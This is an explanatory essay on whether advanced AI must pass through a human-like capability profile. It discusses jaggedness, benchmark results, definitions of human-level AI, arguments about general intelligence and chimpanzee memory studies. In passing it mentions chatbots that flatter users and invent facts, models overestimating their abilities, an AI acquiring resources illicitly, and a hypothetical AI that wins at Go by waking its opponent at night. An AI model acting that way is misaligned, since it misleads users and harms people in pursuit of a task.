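# Must Advanced AI Pass Through a Human-Like Capability Profile?

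## What the question asks

A single artificial intelligence (AI) system can do some things far better than people and other things far worse. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is an example. It scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The test consists of research-level mathematics problems that can take experts weeks to solve, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a post by Epoch AI, the research group that runs it. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 522 questions about images and video clips that any attentive adult should be able to answer, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone stops running after a bus. Astra got 53.6% of them right, compared with 93.1% for twenty human annotators.

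The size of that gap is partly due to how the test was made. Reviewers kept a question only if they all agreed on the answer, which left 522 of 3,466, so people were likely to score well. That does not explain why the models miss so many of the remaining questions. Models also do not fail at easy questions in general. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) found that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of elementary questions correctly on a single try. The figure fell to between 80.5% and 92.4% when a model had to get every closely related variant right on every repeated try. Across the models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

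Forecasters ask when "human-level AI" will arrive, and developers base some of their safety tests on what human experts can do. Both practices tend to rest on the assumption that AI will have roughly the abilities of a human before it exceeds them. Whether AI must pass through such a stage depends heavily on what "human-level" and "must" mean. The answer is trivially yes on one reading and very uncertain on another.

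### Profiles, baselines and jaggedness

A *capability profile* lists a system's performance levels across a set of skills. A single overall score can mislead someone choosing a system for one skill, such as programming. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Astra at 166 on Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164.

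The entries in a profile also depend on the test set-up. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles in the form of games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports 62.7%. ARC Prize used its standard harness, the software around the model, which lets the model carry notes forward as it plays. The difference presumably comes from the set-up, so a profile strictly belongs to a model together with its tools and instructions.

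The *human baseline* is the human performance with which testers compare a system, and it means little until they say which humans. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) names two main choices, a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. Experts make more sense where safety or money is at stake. For instance, testers would compare a model with expert programmers to judge whether it could help with a cyberattack. The choice can determine whether a system falls above or below the baseline, since a model may draft contracts better than the average adult but worse than a lawyer.

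In practice, human baselines often come from whoever was available. *StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from images, used a convenience sample of 30 adults who each answered 60 questions. Their role was to check that people could understand the tasks, and their scores do not estimate how well adults in general would do.

*Jaggedness* is how uneven a system's skills are relative to the human baseline. Scores on different tests come in different units, so Morris and colleagues express each one as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average. They then condense the spread of these numbers into a single jaggedness index. A system has no jaggedness if it scores two standard deviations below the human average on every skill, or two above on every skill.

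Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". It is measured against the human pattern of abilities, which is itself uneven. A typical adult recognises a friend's face at a glance but needs pencil and paper to multiply two four-digit numbers. A model with exactly the same pattern would still count as smooth. Calling an AI system jagged therefore means that its profile differs from the human one. A *human-like profile* is one whose strengths and weaknesses fall roughly where those of humans do. A system could be much weaker or much stronger than a person and still have one, because the term describes only the profile's shape.

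### Three meanings of "human-level"

The strictest meaning is *human-level on every skill*, which requires a system to at least match the human baseline on each skill in the set. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, settled on this meaning. Expert surveys in 2016 and 2022 used a demanding version of it, in which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

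A system is *human-level on average* when it equals the human baseline on some combined score, with some skills above and some below. Morris and colleagues point out that such a system can have a profile quite unlike a human's. Suppose people score 100 on each of four skills, and a system scores 160, 120, 80 and 60. Its average is 105, slightly better than human. If the last two skills count twice as much as the others, the weighted average falls to about 93, and the same system is below human level. Whether AI has reached human level on average therefore depends partly on how the skills are weighted.

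A third meaning is equal value to an employer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) comes close to testing this. Hong gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, though two of the six top its capabilities index. Value also depends on price. AI Impacts distinguishes AI that can do what a human does at any cost from AI that can do it at the cost of a human. AI at human cost matters for the labour market, while AI at any cost matters for questions such as whether an AI might acquire resources by illicit means, which it could do even if it cost far more to run than a person.

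AI Impacts considered a looser notion, a machine "competitive with a human" that has some superhuman talents and lacks some human skills, but rejected it because it is hard to define meaningfully. It gives the example of a microscope, which could already be superhuman in the sense that a company may pay more for it than for a worker. But a machine that equals a person in value need not have the traits that make people ask about human-level AI, such as agency, superior thinking, or a tendency to push people out of work and shape the future.

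Under the strict definition, a system that lacks even one of the required skills does not count as human-level AI. AI Impacts acknowledges that, as a result, the effects people expect from human-level AI may arrive before any system qualifies, and that the first system to qualify will be far better than people at many things.

Public debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI) often uses something in between. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, takes AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer. He judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 nearly meets this definition, and calls it "Jagged AGI" because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Because the definition covers only most tasks, a system could meet it despite severe weaknesses in the rest, so meeting it would be little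 evidence of a human-like profile.

It also helps to distinguish how many kinds of task a system can do from how well it does them, as Musser does in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. "Human-level" usually covers both, but a system can gain one without the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) were general but barely articulate.

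### Three readings of "must"

A combined score that starts below the human value and rises steadily until it is above it must pass the human value on the way, just as a child who grows from 1 metre to 1.8 must pass 1.5. This is true of any combined score with any weights, so we learn almost nothing from it about a system's capability profile. The system that scored 160, 120, 80 and 60 is close to the human average but doesn't resemble a person on any of the four skills.

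The same reasoning applies to single skills, but only if each skill rises gradually. A skill's *crossing time* is the date when a system's performance on it first reaches the human baseline. Developers release models in steps, and a large enough step can take a skill from clearly below human level to clearly above it. On the test by Guo and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 31.2% and the neighbouring version, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 46.6%, a difference of about 15 points. Human scores in the test's four areas range from 89.1% to 97.0%, so a gain of that size from 82% would skip the whole human range. Even if every skill rises gradually, the crossing times may be decades apart.

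The stronger, disputed claim is that all skills must be near the human level *at the same time*. If d is a system's distance from the human baseline on a skill, in standard deviations, and m is the margin that counts as "near", the claim is that on some date d must lie between −m and +m for every skill in the set.

In the simplest case, all skills improve at the same speed. The gap between the strongest and weakest skills never changes, so the date exists only if that gap is at most 2m. With a margin of one standard deviation and a gap of three, the date never comes, because the strongest skill is already at +2 when the weakest reaches −1. If the skills improve by half a standard deviation a year, the strongest and weakest have crossing times six years apart. So the claim holds only if the system's jaggedness is small all along or the weak skills catch up with the strong ones before the strong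 ones get far beyond people.

Astra's results count against the claim for one pair of skills. Astra is already far better than the average adult at mathematics but far worse at reading everyday scenes, so its mathematics would have to get worse for both skills to be near the human level at the same time. A defender of the claim can fairly reply that two tests are not two basic abilities, and that the claim was about broad faculties such as reasoning or memory. But someone then has to specify those faculties, and with a short enough list or a wide enough margin around the human level, almost any system would count as passing through a human-like profile.

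The claim that advanced AI must pass through a human-like profile is also stronger than the claim that it does. One advanced system that took another route would refute it, and it could still be false however many systems took the human-like route. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". If he is right, it is hard to see why a dozen different skills should all reach that point together unless something links them.

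### What a general factor is, and what it is not

One possible tie of this kind is general ability. If all skills reflected a single underlying ability, raising it would raise them all. The statistical evidence for this in humans is that people who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on tests of arithmetic, memory and puzzles. A *general factor* is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in such correlated scores.

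An example shows how little it takes to produce one. Suppose many people take four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.3, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. This is a weak link: a person's score on one test accounts for only 0.3², or 9%, of the variation in another. Put each test on a scale where its variance is 1, so that the total variance is 4. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much of this variance as possible. Here it weights all four equally, and its share is

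(1 + 3 × 0.3) / 4 = 1.9 / 4 = 47.5%.

The 1 is a test's own variance, and 3 × 0.3 is its overlap with the other three. So one dimension covers almost half of the variation even though the tests are only weakly related. Even with four unrelated tests, it would cover 25%. Factor analysis, a related method, counts only the variance the tests share, and gives 30% for the same correlations. Percentages from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same method and a similar number of tests.

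A general factor describes differences among the individuals who took the tests, but it does not show that a single mechanism produces their abilities. Suppose each test draws on a random 30% of a large pool of small, independent mental processes. Any two tests then share about 30% of the processes they use, so they correlate at about 0.3. The first component again explains about 47.5% of the variance, even though no single mechanism produces the abilities.

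Correlations also don't measure levels. If everyone's score on one test goes up by 20 points, every correlation stays the same. A group of AI models could therefore show a very strong general factor even if all of them were far better than people at mathematics and far worse at reading a scene. And a skill in which people hardly differ adds little to the general factor, however much they rely on it.

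In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that one kind of skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. She cites, among other evidence, a finding by Apple researchers that models did substantially worse on arithmetic word problems when irrelevant details were added. This is good evidence of brittleness within one skill, but it leaves open whether the models that lead in mathematics also lead in programming, which is the pattern a general factor would capture.

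### What each kind of evidence could show

Only a theoretical argument could establish the "must" in the disputed claim. It would have to show that some abilities cannot develop without others, or that whatever raises one skill raises the rest in roughly human proportions. The strength of such an argument would depend on its premises about how AI systems learn.

Experiments on animals can supply counterexamples. If a species beats human adults at one task and fails at another that adults find easy, that combination is possible in a working mind, and any argument that rules it out is wrong. The experiments don't show how likely the combination is in an AI system, because evolution and AI training work differently.

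Measurements of AI systems against human baselines are the most direct evidence on the claim, because they show the capability profile at a given date. But the results depend on the choice of tests. Kelly and colleagues, for example, built their exam from questions that at least one model in a trial panel had failed. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a profile made up of such tests would exaggerate how uneven the models are. Comparisons across many models can also show whether skills rise together, but correlations don't measure skill levels, so they can't show how those skills compare with people's.

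The record of what AI has achieved, and in what order, gives crossing times, the dates when AI caught up with people at particular skills. The claim gains support if these dates cluster within a few years and loses support if they are spread over decades. But developers choose what to work on, so a late crossing may reflect a lack of interest or money rather than a hard problem. The record is also incomplete where it matters most, because the skills in which AI still trails people have no crossing time yet.

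## Arguments about whether the path must be human-shaped

Suppose an AI system improves steadily at every skill until all its skills are above the human baseline. It matches the human profile exactly only if every skill reaches the baseline on the same date. If two skills reach it on different dates, the system never matches the profile exactly, because the first skill is already above the baseline when the second reaches it.

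Because its combined score rises steadily, the system must still be human-level on average at some point. That point falls between when its first skill passes human level and when its last one does, because every skill is below human level before the first passes and above it after the last does.

For example, take three skills, A, B and C, that each double every year and cross at years 0, 2 and 5. If 1 stands for human level, their levels are:

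| | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/32 |
| Year 2 | 4 | 1 | 1/8 |
| Year 5 | 32 | 8 | 1 |

The date this system reaches human level on average depends on the kind of average. The ordinary mean of the three levels reaches 1 after about 1.2 years. The geometric mean (the cube root of the three levels multiplied together) takes 2.3 years. The harmonic mean, which a single weak skill pulls down the most, takes 3.6 years.

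Allowing a margin around the human level doesn't help much here. The system comes closest to the human profile at year 2.5, halfway between the first and last crossings, when the skills are at about 5.7, 1.4 and 0.18.

The strongest skill is always 32 times the weakest, because both grow at the same rate. The ratio shrinks only if the lagging skills grow faster than the leading ones. Suppose that from year 0 C doubles every six months, while A still doubles every year. C then reaches human level at year 2.5, when A is already at 5.7 times human level, and catches up with A at year 5, when both are at 32 times human level. For the two to be even at human level, C would have to catch up before A passes that level, or A would have to stall near it until C caught up. Anyone arguing for a human-shaped path has to give a reason to expect one of these.

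The example treats skills as quantities that can double, which makes more sense for typing speed than for tact. The point about crossing times doesn't need this assumption, since it depends only on whether each skill is above or below the baseline. But whether unevenness is shrinking does depend on the units. Between years 0 and 5, the ratio of A to C stays at 32, while the difference grows from about 1 to 31.

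### The case against a human-shaped path

None of this shows how far apart the crossing times are. People who expect them to be far apart rely on four premises: an AI system can be strong at one skill and weak at another, there is no neutral scale for adding up the skills, human performance is not a natural stopping point, and developers have no reason to limit a strong skill.

Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, argues against ranking minds on a ladder, with small animals on the low rungs, humans higher up and AI about to climb past them. He compares this to the old idea of a ladder of evolution. Every living species is the product of the same three billion years of successful reproduction, so a better diagram places them all on the rim of a circle, with none above another. He thinks minds vary in a similar way, each a bundle of many kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember where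 it put thousands of acorns but is dim in other respects. AI would add new bundles, much as engineers achieved flight with propellers and fixed wings, which birds don't have.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call an intelligence *familiar* to the degree that it thinks or acts like a typical human, and *strange* to the degree that it doesn't. They expect AI to be the strangest intelligence people have yet met, because its architecture differs from a brain's, it did not evolve, and its makers chose its goals. AI may therefore be superhuman in one domain and subhuman in another, and make odd errors even where it excels.

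This is a good reason to expect some differences, but it doesn't show how large they will be. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves distinguish between acting like us and using the same mechanisms to do it. A plane and a bird can fly between the same two places, and a system with very unusual inner workings could still have a fairly human-like profile. We can only find out how far apart its skills are by measuring them.

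Chilson and Schwitzgebel also deny that anyone can rank all minds on one scale without making arbitrary choices. To get a single number, someone would have to divide cognition into types of task, give each type a weight, measure the system on all of them and combine the results. One way of doing this might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, and an equally plausible way might give a very different figure. They reject the usual view of AI progress, which they compare to climbing a mountain where everyone who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark, though not all by the same path. They hold that intelligence has no well-defined summit or three-quarter mark.

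They are right about systems with mixed results, which can rank above or below a person depending on how the skills are weighted. But after year 5 in the example, the system beats people at all three skills, so every scale that rewards ability ranks it higher. Kevin Kelly therefore goes too far when he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. The phrase is ambiguous for systems with mixed results, but its meaning is clear once a system is below human level at none of the listed skills. Someone could still object that the list of possible tasks never ends.

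Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that humans are not general at all. They say evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as walking and seeing. Many of these tasks are hard for computers, whereas chess is hard for people but much easier for computers. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, but they say he is good only by human standards, because writing a program that plays far better isn't particularly hard today. If the best human is so far from the limit, nothing about chess would make an AI stop at his level.

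Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a human brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a small fraction of all possible problems. They argue that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

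They would replace human-level generality as the field's goal with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system has it if it can learn to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also learn useful tasks that they can't. They would measure it by how fast the system learns. The AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend general intelligence in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their view is similar, though, in that they also judge generality by how much a system can learn and accept that humans fall short of universal intelligence.

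Writers on this question disagree more about trade-offs. Kevin Kelly argues that no all-purpose mind can do everything as well as specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues add that training a model on one task can harm its performance on another when the two compete for capacity, and they doubt that one AI will be the best at folding both proteins and laundry. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. If such trade-offs are severe, improving one skill would hold others back, and AI would pass human level in different skills at more widely spread times.

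Yudkowsky addresses the theorem in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), where his target is an essay by the AI researcher François Chollet. The theorem covers every possible world, including those in which the past tells you nothing about the future, and we don't live in one of those. He gives the example of predicting a biased coin. A specialist that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal if that happens to be the bias. A more general method, Laplace's rule, puts the chance of heads at

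(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

after M heads and N tails. It starts at 50%, gets close to 73% within a couple of hundred flips, and would learn a bias of 7% just as well. The general method loses a little at the start and works for many more coins.

There are also practical examples of systems becoming more general with little loss of performance. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a variant of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, went on to break records in chess and excel at Atari video games. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves acknowledge that one system could match specialists by containing them and sending each task to the right one. Developers would still have to decide which specialist to improve first, but improving one skill would not necessarily weaken another.

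The premise that developers won't hold a strong skill back comes from the philosopher Susan Schneider's *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024). She uses *strict AGI* for an AI whose behaviour on cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from that of a normal human, and *savant system* for one with extreme abilities and significant deficits compared with people. She classes chatbots as savant systems, since they can write ten pages in seconds but also invent facts and tell users what they want to hear. To become strict AGIs, they would have to lose some strengths as well as overcome their weaknesses, and she finds it difficult to see why designers would "tamp down" a strength just to meet a definition. A savant system could therefore become superintelligent by overcoming its weaknesses, without ever being a strict AGI.

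This is a very strong argument against an exact match, but strict AGI is easy to argue against. A system that reasoned just like a person but a thousand times faster would fail the definition, even though many people would still call its profile human-like. The argument is stronger when the system's strength is something like mathematical ability, which would belong on any list of cognitive skills.

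If all four premises hold, they support AI Impacts' conclusion that the first machine to reach human level on every skill would be far above people at many of them. In the example, that machine arrives in year 5, with skill levels of 32, 8 and 1.

### Two kinds of pull

Five reasons support the opposite view. Each describes an influence that would bring an AI system's skills closer together. Some of these influences would bring every skill near human level at about the same time, while others would close the gaps between skills, possibly far above human level. Closing the gaps could produce a system with a human-like pattern of strengths and weaknesses, even if it was never roughly as able as a person across the board.

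Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* discusses an argument of the second kind from Chollet, who compares increasing intelligence to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller, with little left to gain once the ball is nearly round. If skills have upper limits, a leading skill will improve more slowly as it nears its limit, and the others can catch up. But there is no reason for these limits to be equally far above human ability. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly, while the best chess player is far from perfect. A system at the limit of every skill would therefore still be jagged relative to the human baseline.

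### One core ability

The most ambitious of the five reasons is that a single reasoning ability improves all skills. Yudkowsky makes this case in the encyclopedia entry *General intelligence*. Human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet people can learn a vastly wider range of things, including many that evolution cannot have prepared them for, such as launching a space probe or proving a theorem. Yudkowsky infers that these tasks require much of the same mental work, and that human brains became better at it.

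He thinks we tend to underestimate how much tasks have in common. To an ancient Greek, captaining a ship, forging metal and fighting with a spear would have seemed unrelated. Someone who knows about the brain might notice that all three involve planning in stages and correcting movements as they happen. Since we still don't know how the brain learns so many things, there are presumably more such links to find.

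The strength of the core-ability argument for AI depends on whether most important skills are closely related. A system that can drive blue cars can also drive red ones, and a developer would have to go out of their way to prevent it. But Yudkowsky accepts that some abilities are separate, since programs play superhuman Go without being able to do much else.

Even a strong shared core would not ensure that the skills reach human level at the same time. Suppose that improvements in a shared ability cause A, B and C to double every year, as they do in the table. They still reach human level at years 0, 2 and 5. To reach it together, they would also need to start equally far below it, which a shared core doesn't guarantee.

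Yudkowsky distinguishes general intelligence from human-level performance. People inherited special abilities for running, throwing stones and outwitting one another. An AI could lack these and be weaker than a person overall, yet still be general. It could also have special abilities that people lack. He suggests that an AI able to rewrite its own code might give itself special algorithms for programming and easily write bug-free code, whereas human programmers have to use brain areas that evolved for seeing and hearing.

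There is also some doubt about how much of a core today's systems have. In The Yale Review, Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying in autumn 2025 that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people". This is a serious problem for anyone who expects current models' abilities to even out by themselves. It is weaker evidence about future methods, because Yudkowsky's argument starts from what human brains can do, not from any existing AI.

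### Human data and human jobs

A language model learns largely from what people have written, drawn and recorded. If it mainly imitates them, its skills should approach the level of the people it learns from and then improve more slowly. Its strongest skills would then stay near human level while the others caught up, which is what a human-shaped path requires.

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) offer the most developed account of how data shapes an AI's profile. They argue that AI is better at abilities for which it has richer data. They use "cognitive dark matter" to mean human abilities that strongly affect what people do but leave few traces in text or images, such as knowing the limits of one's own ability, dropping a strategy that isn't working, learning throughout life and understanding other people's feelings. They propose recording more of the process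 behind human behaviour, using eye-tracking, brain recordings and people thinking aloud as they work, with about 500 hours of data as a first milestone. If they are right, training on this data should make AI profiles more human-like.

The account fits some weaknesses better than others. Errors in visual perception caused most of the wrong answers on the elementary exam by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, although Mineault and colleagues rely on a classification that counts visual perception among the abilities AI has already mastered. The web is full of pictures of everyday scenes, so a shortage of raw images can't be the whole explanation. Those images may, however, lack the information about human perception that Mineault and colleagues want to collect.

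Human data comes from many people. A model that learned law from lawyers and medicine from doctors could know more than any single person without beating the best lawyer or doctor at anything. So even perfect imitation could produce a capability profile that no human has.

AI can also learn without imitating humans. AlphaGo started from many human games. Less than two years later, as Yudkowsky recounts in his MIRI essay, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, played only against itself and far surpassed any human in three days. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the same approach to work wherever the objective is well defined. It is likely to make AI's abilities uneven, because skills with a clear test of success can go far beyond human level, while skills that depend on human examples may stay near it for longer.

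Many developers want AI to have a human-like profile, which is another reason to expect one. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) shows that human-level intelligence has been an explicit goal of AI research from the start. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine imitates a person. In 1961 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented their General Problem Solver as a program that "simulates human thought". Nils Nilsson later described the goal as machines that can do every job people are paid to do. A company that wants to replace a worker has to improve the AI wherever it falls short of the worker, so this goal helps lagging skills grow fast enough to catch up.

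However, a job sets a minimum for each skill, not a maximum. An employer won't object if an AI bookkeeper does arithmetic a million times faster than a human one. OpenAI's charter, which Goldfeder and colleagues quote, sets a goal of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this goal by far outperforming people at most of that work while being useless at the rest. There is also no economic pressure to develop abilities that nobody pays for.

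Some critics would also change the goal. Dietrich and colleagues point out that there are already plenty of humans, and they argue for AI that makes up for human weaknesses instead. Developers who followed this advice would deliberately make AI strong where people are weak.

Developers may also miss the weaknesses they want to fix. Mineault and colleagues examined the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, three leading models from late 2025. They found only two that clearly tested the abilities that AI research has rarely explored. One was a set of puzzles that tested whether a model could work out unfamiliar rules, and the other was a customer-support test that required it to understand what a user wanted. Companies that optimise for benchmarks like these 37 will tend to improve the abilities they already measure.

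### Weak links and self-repair

An AI may fail at a complex task because it lacks a single ability, which gives developers a reason to find and fix weaknesses. In *General intelligence*, Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI trying to win a real game of Go against a human. It might do better if it woke its opponent with a phone call the night before, but it could only think of this if it knew about sleep and people as well as phones.

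If a task consists of independent steps that must all succeed, its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose a system has a 99% chance of success at each of nine steps and a 50% chance at a tenth. It completes the task about 46% of the time. Improving its weakest skill would help far more than improving the others. Raising the weak step to 90% brings the success rate to about 82%, while perfecting the other nine brings it only to 50%.

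This is a good argument that the capability floor, the level of a system's weakest skills, will rise. It doesn't show that the strong skills will stay near human level. It also rests on the assumption that a system can get past a weakness only by acquiring the missing human ability, and Mineault and colleagues report evidence against that. They looked at the length of software tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people, and found that it rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, a factor of 240. Such long tasks might seem to require a human-like ability to notice mistakes and recover from them.

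To check this, Mineault and colleagues compared the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time with the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. A smaller ratio means that success declines more slowly as tasks get longer. The ratio is about 0.32 for a system whose risk of failure stays constant as it works, 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Mythos, and 0.04 for people. The human figure is a rough estimate, but the gap is large. If people and a typical model both had a 50% chance of completing a 90-minute task, these ratios imply that people would have about a 20% chance at a 16-hour task and the model about 3%. Since the ratio for models has barely changed, they conclude that models have managed longer tasks mainly by making fewer errors per step, not by recovering from errors as people do.

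Some weaknesses may also be very hard to fix. Mollick's example in *The Shape of AI* is that language models don't permanently remember or learn from new tasks. He thinks this could be harder to solve than researchers expect, and that we might get extremely capable AI whose abilities "never quite fully overlap with human tasks".

An AI that can improve itself might find a solution that its developers can't. Yudkowsky describes a version of this argument that doesn't depend on a core ability. An AI that is very good at programming might be able to build itself new specialised skills easily, whereas a human brain can't evolve new areas in any useful amount of time. Many other abilities could then become superhuman, even if they had little in common. This is probably the best reason to expect lagging skills to catch up quickly, but the result would be a superhuman profile rather than a human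 one. The AI has to be very good at programming before the process starts, and may well improve its programming further before it turns to anything else.

It would also have to notice what it is bad at. Mineault and colleagues cite a series of studies in which AI models consistently overestimated their own abilities. They also asked three leading models from late 2025 to build a web app for practising checkmates in one move. The models could write a working chessboard but often filled it with invalid positions. In a separate session, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, stuck to its failing approach even after repeated feedback, although it had already imported a chess library that could have checked the positions. Mineault and colleagues expected later models to fix this problem, so the example is weak evidence about today's systems, but it does show that a model can have the tools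 to repair a weakness without using them.

Other skills depend on information that programming cannot supply. Kevin Kelly argues that an AI could not work out how cells age by thinking about existing research, because someone has to run new experiments, and living cells take time to respond. If so, an AI that improved itself would advance faster in fields such as mathematics, where it can check its own work, than in those that need experiments. The gap between its best and worst skills could widen before it narrowed. Coey writes in *On Jaggedness* that this gap has already been growing, because the best performance keeps rising while the worst remains well below human level.

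The whole transition might be short if the lagging skills caught up quickly. A commenter on *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI*, a post that objects to drawing humans and AI on a single line, accepted that AI abilities are uneven but defended the graphs. They expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, in which case a single line would be accurate enough. The three skills in the table take exactly five years from the first crossing to the last. That period would be barely visible on a graph covering a century, but people using the system in year 2 would find it four times as good as a person at one skill and an eighth as good at another.

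## Tasks on which animals match or beat humans

One premise of the case against the view that AI must follow a human-like path is that a mind can be strong at one skill and weak at another. Researchers have reported several cases in which an ape or a bird seems to match or beat people at a task requiring memory or judgement. The most famous of these advantages becomes much smaller when people also practise the task.

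### A chimpanzee's memory for numerals

In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) studied three mother-offspring pairs of chimpanzees at Kyoto University. One mother, Ai, already used Arabic numerals to label quantities. The other five chimpanzees had taken part in many experiments, but none involving numerals. When the young chimpanzees were four, the researchers began teaching the pairs to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in ascending order, wherever they appeared on a touchscreen.

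About a year later they added a memory test called the masking task. As soon as a chimpanzee touched the lowest numeral, white squares covered the others, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. A random guess would be right only once in 120 trials with five numerals and once in 362,880 with nine. All six chimpanzees mastered the task. The young generally did better than their mothers, and Ai's son Ayumu did best.

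In the masking task, a chimpanzee can look at the screen for as long as it likes before the first touch. To compare chimpanzees with humans, Inoue and Matsuzawa fixed the viewing time and tested Ai, Ayumu and nine university students. Five numerals appeared for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares replaced them. The shortest time leaves almost no chance to move the eyes around the screen.

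The students and Ai got worse as the time got shorter, and Ai scored below the students' average. Roberts and Quillinan, who later ran their own version of the test, report in *The Chimp Challenge* that Ayumu stayed at about 80% throughout, while Ai and the students fell to between 20% and 40% at 210 milliseconds. The chimpanzee advantage in the published comparison therefore comes from one young chimpanzee, the best of three, tested against nine people.

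The study also compared a highly practised animal with beginners. Each chimpanzee did ten sessions of 50 trials, and each student did one. Ayumu had also practised much more than that. According to a post on the cognitive science site cogsci.nl, which cites the study's supplementary data, he did four sessions a day, five or six days a week. If those sessions also had 50 trials, he did at least 1,000 trials a week, 20 times what a student did in total.

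In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people practice at the task, and their accuracy matched Ayumu's. Two people are too few to show how common the ability is, but their results show that humans can acquire it. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2021) reports that people who followed Ayumu's training protocol in a study by Cook and Wilson (2010) got 90% of trials right, compared with his 80%.

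The five-numeral test also demands less memory than it seems to. Read and colleagues point out that the last numeral is a forced choice, because only one square remains. In the timed test, an animal that remembers four locations therefore gets all five right. One that remembers only the first three has a 50% chance of guessing the order of the last two. If Ayumu remembered four locations on 58% of trials and three on the rest, his expected score would be

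0.58 × 100% + 0.42 × 50% = 79%,

which is the figure that Silberberg and Kearns give for him at 210 milliseconds. Estimates of how much people can hold in mind usually range from about four items to about seven, so this is well within human reach.

The better case for Ayumu rests on longer sequences. Roberts and Quillinan, and Read and colleagues, cite a later report by Matsuzawa of 80% accuracy with eight numerals shown for 210 milliseconds. By the same reasoning, that requires taking in six or seven locations at a single glance. In *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?*, the primatologist Frans de Waal puts the number at nine and writes that no human has managed this so far. De Waal may be combining two tests. Ayumu did complete the masking task with nine numerals, but in that task Ayumu chose how long to look.

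Roberts and Quillinan turned the timed test into an online game to look for people who could match Ayumu. About 170 people played some 16,500 trials in a month. With five numerals, 66 of them came within 5% of Ayumu's score at 210 milliseconds or less. This result probably overstates the players' ability. Their numerals were always consecutive, starting from 1, which makes the test easier, and half of them completed no more than 24 trials, so some of the high scores must be luck. Someone who gets 60% right in the long run has about a one in three chance of getting at least four out of five trials right.

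With nine numerals at 210 milliseconds, the players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, or 3%. The best player got 18% right over 174 trials. Few can have practised as much as Ayumu, so these scores don't show how well people could do, but even the best score is far below 80%.

Matsuzawa has since replied to the critics in *Primate Memory*. He accepts that people improve with practice but maintains that nobody has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals in the masking task. His only reference for this is a video. He says people can typically do the task if they first study the screen for ten to twenty seconds, so Ayumu's remaining advantage is mainly speed. The claim of chimpanzee superiority has failed for five numerals but is plausible for eight or nine, where it needs a test against people with comparable training.

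### What kind of memory it is

Read and colleagues doubt that Ayumu is using working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while doing something with it. The white squares may not erase the brief after-image of the numerals, so he could be reading them from that image as it fades. They exclude his results and estimate chimpanzees' working memory at about two items, compared with about seven for people.

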